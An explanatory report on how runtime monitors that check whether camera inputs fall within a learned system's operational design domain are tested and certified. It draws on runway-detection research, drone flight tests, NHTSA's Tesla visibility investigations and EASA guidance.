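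Moderate frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the gate rejected no more images than when they were unaltered. The gate's four measures probably miss the damage this blur does to the outline of a small, distant runway. Frosted blur imitates the view through frosted glass, usually by blurring the image slightly and moving pixels to nearby positions. Brightness, saturation and entropy depend only on which pixel values an image contains, so moving pixels doesn't change them. The edge measure can respond, but blurring removes edges while moving pixels creates new ones, and at moderate severity the two effects may roughly cancel.

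Under moderate frosted blur, adding the feature gate reduced the share of images that were wrong and accepted only from 32.7% to 27.5%. Under heavy noise, the feature gate alone would have accepted 76.9% of all images with a wrong answer. The gate examines the features of runways that the network has detected, so it may have nothing to examine if noise hides the runway completely.

The written ODD excludes fog, so every foggy image that the appearance gate accepts is strictly a false acceptance, whether or not the network finds the runway. The false-acceptance rate is 60% in light fog, 21% in moderate fog and 5% in heavy fog.

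### Checking that runway features are present

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026) proposes a check that rejects an image unless it finds evidence of a runway. The landing system uses a network that estimates where the runway's four corners are in the image. The network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers.

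The researchers searched these descriptions for recurring patterns and found a set of 512. Combining only eight at a time reproduces over 90% of the variation in the descriptions. Some patterns respond to runway markings and edges, and others to the look of one image source, such as the texture of a particular flight simulator.

The researchers compared how often each pattern occurs in images from two simulators and two satellite services. They called the half whose frequency varied least across these sources "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". The contentful half accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance on the patterns when it located the corners.

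The gate starts from a negative number, adds a positive weight for each selected pattern that is active, and converts the total into a probability that the image is in scope. Suppose it starts at −3, the pattern for runway edges has a weight of 2, and the pattern for threshold markings has a weight of 2.5. If both patterns are active, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. If only the runway-edge pattern is active, the total is −1 and the probability is 0.27.

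With 34 of the 512 patterns, the gate reached an AUC of 0.96, which guarantees only that the FPR95 is at most 80%. The test was also fairly easy, because the outside images were crops from the same photographs with all four corners of the runway out of the frame. It measured whether the gate can detect that the runway is missing, and did not include steep approaches or smeared lenses.

The network can be inaccurate even when an image contains every runway feature. Its median error on test images was 1.9 pixels and its mean error was 4.4 pixels. On a typical approach, an error above two pixels can make the aircraft's estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres.

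### Flight tests at the German Aerospace Center

The appearance gate's four measures come from work that included real flights. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) considers an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site. A network is used to detect people in images from a downward-facing camera, and a monitor checks whether the network is operating in the conditions it was designed for.

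The aircraft itself may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second. The network's ODD is narrower:

- a height of 20 to 50 metres above the ground
- a speed of at most 10 metres per second
- a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical
- a position inside one of four overlapping areas of the airfield

The researchers set these limits from the available training data and their own engineering judgement. Checking even a simple limit, such as height above the ground, can require more than one source of information. Satellite navigation gives the height above a standard model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor subtracts the terrain's height, which it looks up on a map. An error in the map would shift the boundary of the domain.

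In October 2022, researchers flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over an airfield near Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people. On six of the flights they deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The flights produced 6,993 images, and they labelled a random sample of 587.

| Images | Precision (share of detections that are real) | Recall (share of mannequins detected) |
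|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The limits separated conditions in which the network works well from those in which it doesn't. But the network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, and missing a person is the dangerous error because the aircraft would go on to land.

The monitor also correctly followed the drone from one area to the next along its planned route, and flagged when the drone left the route to fly home. A timer showed that the drone took too long to reach one waypoint and never came close enough to another.

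For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy were similar to those on the other flights, but the edge measure fell sharply. It never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated all the images. This is encouraging for detecting smeared lenses, but the flight tested only one kind of blur, which was strong enough to remove most edges. The results for frosted blur suggest that the measure can fail to detect blur that leaves the amount of edges unchanged.

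The flights could show that such a monitor runs on board and that its limits matter for the network's accuracy. The researchers planned each exit from the ODD in advance, so the flights did not test how well the monitor handles an unexpected exit. The flights also did not test an automatic response to a rejection, because the researchers had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot.

### Tesla's visibility detector

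On public roads, the best-documented case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise constantly. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar and rely on cameras alone. It added a "degradation detection system" to check one condition of the operational design domain (ODD), whether the cameras can see well enough, and to warn the driver when they can't.

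The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA closed the first stage in March 2026, and its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne particles, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

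Until a late alert comes, the monitor is falsely accepting inputs outside the certified domain. The driver has no reason to take over before the alert and may not be able to once it comes.

Those are the agency's findings about individual crashes, but the claim that the detector has a safety defect is still an allegation. NHTSA has moved the case to the next stage of investigation, an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In the file for that stage, NHTSA raises concerns about both the original and updated detectors and adds six more incidents for study.

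Tesla started work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Tesla has said publicly that a newer technique, "direct photon counting", eliminates the loss of vision that glare causes.

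NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asks for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms for both versions of the detector. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and then alert the driver, and why a 2024 update changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A further question concerns the trade-off between false alarms and false acceptances, asking what detection performance Tesla gave up when it reduced unnecessary braking.

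Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the one on unnecessary braking.

Outsiders may not see Tesla's answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked responses secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them. A later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Federal crash records are also partly blacked out, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The three crashes they describe are not by themselves evidence against the visibility detector, because a system can be engaged in a crash while still within its operating conditions.

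A second investigation concerned Actually Smart Summon, which lets an owner move a car remotely with an app. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025) included crashes in which the operator had too little time to react. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that Tesla released six updates to improve the detection of blocked cameras. Further updates reduced the number of blockages that the system missed in wet and snowy conditions. NHTSA closed the case without further action because incidents were few and minor, which does not show how often the detector still misses a blocked camera.

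### What the field adds to benchmarks

Benchmarks usually score images one at a time and ignore how long a gate takes to decide. The crash files show that timing can matter as much as detection. In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) trained a network to reconstruct synthetic road scenes at dawn, expecting it to do worse on scenes from other seasons, weather and times of day. The reconstruction errors for single images of dawn and of other scenes overlapped. Averages over 50 consecutive images separated them without a mistake, but averaging delays the decision.

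At five images a second, those 50 images take ten seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres. That delay may be acceptable at nightfall, but not when the car turns a corner into low sun.

Field records also cover how people respond to warnings. Even when the detector is right, a warning can fail because the driver doesn't notice a yellow message without a sound, and AUC doesn't measure this kind of failure.

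But crash records are not enough to calculate a false-acceptance rate. There is usually no report if the detector warns of fog in time, or if it misses the fog and nothing is in the way, so the nine crashes could come from a hundred encounters with poor visibility or from ten million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give crashes per mile. Calculating a false-acceptance rate also requires knowing how many times the cars met glare, fog or dust, and what the detector did each time.

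### Why rare exits leave few cases

Even complete records would contain few useful cases if a system seldom leaves its domain. Showing with 95% confidence that a gate's false-acceptance rate is below 1% requires about 300 independent exits, all caught by the gate. If one flight in a thousand leaves the domain, collecting that many exits would take about 300,000 flights. Somebody also has to identify the exits without relying on the gate, because the count must include any that the gate wrongly accepts.

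Planned exits are much quicker to collect. But a gate that caught all six flights on which Torens and colleagues broke a limit could still miss up to 39% of similar flights, at the same level of confidence. The thousands of images help less than the same number of independent images would, because images from one flight are so alike. For the same reason, Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway together when they split their data into training and validation sets.

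More planned flights would narrow the limit, but only for the kinds of exit that engineers think of testing.

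## Certifying the gate itself

A certificate for a gate can cover three separate claims: that the code implements its rule, that the rule correctly decides whether an input belongs to a written set, and that the written set matches the conditions the engineers intended. Suppose the landing gate should reject descents steeper than 3.8 degrees. If a programmer types 8.3, the code doesn't implement the rule. If the angle sensor reads low, correct code still accepts aircraft outside the cone. And if ice on the wings makes the approach unsafe but nobody wrote that down, a gate that enforces the cone perfectly will still accept an icy aircraft.

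| Claim | Rule on measured quantities | Learned gate on images |
|---|---|---|
| The code implements the rule | Provable | Provable in principle, but rounding errors are harder to bound |
| The rule decides membership in the written set | Provable, given a limit on sensor error | Provable if the set is written in terms the gate computes, such as a box of neuron values; otherwise estimated from tests |
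| The written set matches the intended conditions | Not provable | Not provable, and harder to review |

### Verified code and rounding

A rule-based gate is a short program, and verification tools can prove that it follows its specification on every input. Tobler and colleagues did this for their robustness certifier. ModelPlex derives the monitor's formula from a verified model, but the formula is about real numbers and computers round, so it still has to be turned into a program that accounts for rounding.

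Most computers store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of binary digits. The 32-bit number closest to 0.08, the cone's lower limit on distance in nautical miles, is about 0.0799999982. A gate that uses this number accepts aircraft a few micrometres too close to the runway. This error is tiny compared with any sensor error, and engineers can remove it by rounding each limit towards the inside of the cone.

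Rounding is a bigger problem in a neural network. In the same 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Suppose a detector computes (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 and rejects the input if the result is above 0.5. The exact answer is 1, so a proof using real numbers would show that the detector rejects the input. But the computed result is 0, so the detector accepts it. Doing the subtraction first gives the right answer, so the decision can depend on the order in which the processor does the operations. Real networks rarely contain numbers this large, but they add thousands of positive and negative terms that nearly cancel.

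To make a proof hold for the running code, engineers can bound the total rounding error and leave a margin. If the threshold is 0.5 and rounding can change a score by at most 0.01, they have to prove that the exact score is above 0.51. Tobler and colleagues' certifier avoids rounding by using exact fractions, but this cannot undo rounding in a network whose outputs the gate uses.

The network on board may also differ from the one in the proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied this problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the network moves from the development computer to the aircraft. For example, if engineers store the weights with fewer bits to save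 memory, they have a new network and must either repeat the proof or bound the difference between the two networks.

The white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists floating-point effects and unpredictable response times among the known concerns, but leaves both out of scope. Response time matters for a gate too, as the late alerts in the Tesla crashes showed.

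### Membership in the written set

For a rule on measured quantities, the remaining source of error is the difference between the measured and true values. If the angle sensor is accurate to within 0.1 degrees, a gate that accepts readings up to 3.7 degrees is sound for the 3.8-degree limit. However, it may reject aircraft whose true angle is between 3.6 and 3.8 degrees. The proof also holds only if the sensor is working, which must be checked separately.

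A learned gate can have the same kind of proof if engineers define the domain by what the gate computes, such as a box of neuron values. However, they can't tell which images the box contains by reading the neuron intervals. If the domain is instead described in ordinary terms, such as "clear daylight", there is no formula to compare the gate with. Ball certificates can prove rejection only near known examples from outside the domain, so engineers have to use tests to estimate how the gate behaves elsewhere.

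Where a gate sits in the processing chain can also change which set it checks. Cima and colleagues give the example of a very dark image that software brightens to a standard level. The result has normal brightness but may contain less information than an image taken in good light. A gate that measures brightness after this step accepts the image, although it would have rejected the original.

### Whether the engineers wrote down the right set

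No proof can show that a written domain matches what its designers intended. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a model for take-off whose domain limits altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). The specification stops at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude these aircraft or they missed a requirement, and there is no way to tell which from the gate's code.

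Air temperature is a worse omission because it affects the Mach number but isn't in the specification. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, an input at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet is within both the Mach and altitude limits, but the model gives a response suited to Mach 0.225. They warn that monitoring may never detect such inputs. If engineers knew which measurement would reveal the problem, they would already have added it to the domain.

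Some errors move an out-of-range value into range, as when software turns 20,000 feet into 2,000. To catch these, Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent inputs, such as altitudes from two different kinds of sensor. For missing parameters, they rely mainly on careful work during design, and sometimes on noticing that the model's output is out of range.

Engineers have little official help with that design work. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that EASA tells developers to define the domain but not which tools or methods to use. They propose starting with a description of how people will use the system, including scenarios outside its operating conditions. From this, developers derive the system's domain, divide the system's functions among components, and write a table of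 ranges and distributions for each component that contains a learned model. Werner and colleagues tried this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a very large table of manoeuvres. The resulting domain was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task, which makes it easier to review, though a detailed table can still be incomplete.

#### Coverage of the domain

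Coverage is how fully the training or test data span the written domain. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats it as something applicants must demonstrate to EASA, and links it to two of the agency's objectives, DM-08 on data and LM-16 on the learned model.

The number of images needed for full coverage grows quickly with the number of quantities. If engineers divide each of the landing cone's six quantities into ten ranges, there are a million combinations. The 7,868 images that Dario and colleagues kept could cover at most 0.8% of them. A weaker requirement is to cover every combination of ranges for each pair of quantities. The 15 pairs have 100 combinations each, and the same number of images could cover all 1,500 if they were well spread. But a test set that meets this requirement could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as a steep, distant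 approach with the aircraft banked.

Some combinations also can't occur. In Kaakai and colleagues' take-off domain, one corner is a stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways. Somebody has to justify each such exclusion, since an unjustified one leaves part of the domain untested.

Test data that covers the domain supports claims about the network's accuracy and the gate's false alarms. Claims about false acceptances need tests on inputs outside the domain, and that region has no natural limits. A dataset that covers every combination of altitude and Mach number may still come entirely from cold days.

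### How many outside inputs a test needs

For most learned gates on images, engineers have to estimate the false-acceptance rate by testing. If a gate wrongly accepts a share p of outside inputs, the probability that it rejects all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, engineers therefore need to test about 3/p outside inputs, and the gate must reject all of them.

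That is about 3,000 outside inputs for a limit of one in a thousand, and 3 million for one in a million. A single failure raises the 3,000 to about 4,700. In the best case for near images on ImageNet, the gate accepts a quarter of them, so we would expect it to fail by about the fourth input.

A gate's true failure rate must be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. A gate with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 inputs without a failure. For a 95% chance, the rate must be about one in 58,000.

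A gate that is retrained after failing its test needs fresh test data. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the same test data can invalidate the guarantee unless engineers carefully control the reuse. If 20 versions all have a true rate of one in a thousand and fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Engineers who change a rule-based gate can usually rerun its proof instead.

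All these figures depend on the test inputs being a random sample of the outside inputs the gate will receive, so they do not apply to an attacker's inputs.

### A certificate for one failure in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for learned systems that needs no access to their internals. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the kinds of disturbance the system must withstand. The developer then tests whether the system stays within the failure limit. Fixing this limit publicly beforehand is sensible because it stops the developer from choosing whichever standard the system meets.

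The testing method, RoMA, makes many randomly perturbed copies of one image and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong class for each. It fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and calculates how often the confidence would cross a threshold. An extension, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error.

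Levy and Perl's example is a failure limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. They explain that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size in advance, but they don't calculate it. For a sampling error of at most t and an allowed chance α of being wrong, the inequality requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²).

With t = 10⁻⁹ and α = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives n of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73,000 years at a million images a second. A test that allows no failures needs only ln(1/α)/p, or about 4.6 × 10⁹ images, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed. The sample sizes differ because Hoeffding's inequality allows for results that vary as widely as possible, which makes n grow with 1/t². The zero-failure test only rules out failure rates of p or more, so its sample grows with 1/p.

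Even the smaller number of images is unattainable if each must be an independent sample of real driving. Disturbed copies of a few thousand photographs are easy to produce, but they show only how the network behaves near those photographs.

RoMA's use of a normal distribution doesn't solve the problem. One in a billion corresponds to a value six standard deviations above the mean, and a few thousand samples will rarely include one beyond four, so they can't be used to check whether the distribution is still normal where the failures occur. In one comparison that Levy and Perl cite, RoMA estimated a robustness of 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That difference of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

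In the example, Levy and Perl also take the limit of 10⁻⁹ from aviation, where it applies to each hour of operation, but their test measures failures per input. A camera taking ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If a failure on any one of them could cause an accident, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The procedure also samples only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance, so a pedestrian whom the network always misses would never count as a failure.

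Levy and Perl state that their certificate does not cover inputs outside the certified domain, and that the system needs a monitor to detect them and start a safe manoeuvre. Certifying that monitor requires separate evidence.

### Multiplying the risks

A false acceptance causes harm only if the system leaves its domain, the gate accepts the input and the output is harmful. The probability of harm is

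Pr(exit) × Pr(accepted, given an exit) × Pr(harmful output, given an exit and acceptance).

This can greatly reduce how reliable the gate must be. Suppose the limit is one harmful event in a billion flights, the aircraft leaves its domain on one flight in a thousand, and one in ten accepted outputs is harmful. The gate may then accept one outside input in 100,000. Showing this by testing takes about 300,000 independent exits in which the gate never accepts an outside input, compared with 3 billion flights to test the whole system directly.

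The calculation depends on the last factor, which concerns only the inputs the gate accepts. Suppose that in 10,000 exits, the network gives a harmful output 1,000 times and the gate accepts 100 inputs. If the two errors are independent, about 10 of the accepted inputs lead to harm. If the network also fails on every input the gate wrongly accepts, all 100 do, and the risk is ten times the simple product.

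A gate is likely to make errors on the same inputs as the network when both use the same camera, training images or internal features. Dario and colleagues' appearance gate rejected 19% of images with moderate frosted blur, but only 15% of the blurred images that the network got wrong. The gate was therefore slightly worse at catching the network's mistakes than rejecting 19% of the images at random.

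Engineers could measure the last factor directly, but a good gate makes this difficult. Showing that at most one in ten accepted outputs is harmful requires 29 accepted inputs with no harmful output. If the gate accepts one outside input in 100,000, collecting 29 takes about 2.9 million exits. Engineers could instead assume that every accepted output is harmful. The gate could then accept at most one outside input in a million, which takes about 3 million exits to test. Without a good argument that the errors are independent, the reduction in testing is therefore much smaller than it first appears.

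Aviation engineers already face this problem in ordinary systems. EASA describes in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning how these engineers treat development errors as a possible common cause of several failures and look for them with common mode analysis. For a learned gate, this would mean asking which changes in the image could affect both the gate and the network. A position gate that uses satellite navigation has less in common with a camera network than any gate that reads the same image does.

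The formula also needs a clear unit, because a rate per image can look much safer than the rate per exit. If an exit lasts for 100 images and the gate accepts each independently with probability 1%, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

Levy and Perl instead split the risk by condition. They multiply the failure probability under each condition (glare, lens scratches and sensor noise) by how often it occurs, and add the results. This helps engineers see where most of the risk comes from. But scratches can make glare worse, which separate tests would miss, and the total omits conditions that nobody listed.

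### What EASA asks of domain monitoring

EASA's concept paper gives guidance, ahead of formal rules, for systems that assist people or work with them. In objective EXP-05, EASA asks applicants to design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution. In other objectives, it asks for monitoring of the system's outputs and confidence, and for a record of the results.

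A single input is enough to check whether a value is within range, but comparing the distribution of inputs with the training data requires many of them. If every approach in a month came in at 3.7 degrees, each would be inside the cone, but together they would be unlike the varied approaches in the training data. EASA expects developers to look for this kind of drift in data from daily operation.

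Detecting that an input is outside the ODD may not be enough, so EASA expects applicants to combine monitoring with functions that keep the system working as intended or at least keep the aircraft safe. EASA considers monitoring relatively simple for a few measured quantities but much more complicated for images, for which it suggests out-of-distribution detectors as one option. The objective does not specify an acceptable false-acceptance rate.

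Aviation software gets an assurance level based on how serious its failure would be, from A for catastrophic effects to E for none. EASA says it will initially accept no level A or B items inside a machine-learning component. A learned gate therefore could not be the only protection against a catastrophic failure. A rule-based gate might be, but engineers would probably have to build it as conventional software outside the learned component.

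#### The earlier study with Daedalean

Cima and colleagues, who did the work behind *CoDANN II* in 2020 and 2021, conclude that OOD detection cannot give a definite yes or no, because it consists of statistical tests that provide evidence for or against a hypothesis.

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, so detectors usually reduce it to a few measurements, such as brightness and contrast. Very different images can have the same measurements.

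They also criticise a common argument for gates, which is that a trusted monitor and a simple backup can make it safe to use an untrusted network. An industry standard from 2017, ASTM F3269-17, describes such a design for drones. EASA has not recognised it as an accepted way to comply with its rules. Cima and colleagues raise three objections:

- The backup may be the hardest part. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but stopping on a runway may be more dangerous than continuing.
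- Recognising danger may take a system as complex as the one it monitors. To notice another aircraft on the runway, a monitor needs to see about as well as the landing system does.
- The combined system can behave in unexpected ways, especially when control switches from one part to the other.

They point out that even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, however frequent, without making the network perform any better.

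They consider OOD detection essential, but they want the detector to undergo a statistical analysis similar to the network's. They also assign a high assurance level to the network, the detector and the filtering software as a unit. Under this approach, engineers who add a gate still have to provide evidence about the network.

The objections are weaker for a gate with a simple rule and an easy fallback. Checking six numbers against a cone is much simpler than finding a runway, and a pilot who is already watching the approach can take over. The objections apply fully to a learned image gate on an aircraft without a pilot.

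### Rules and standards in draft

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first element of a two-stage proposal. When EASA (2026) summarised its work for a conference of aviation authorities in September, it still listed only this first element.

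EASA published a new draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or knowledge. EASA (2026) also extended it to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. A gate in such a system may have nobody to hand over to, so its fallback has to be automatic.

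The most relevant industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE, which writes standards for European aviation equipment, is preparing it with the engineering body SAE International as ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.
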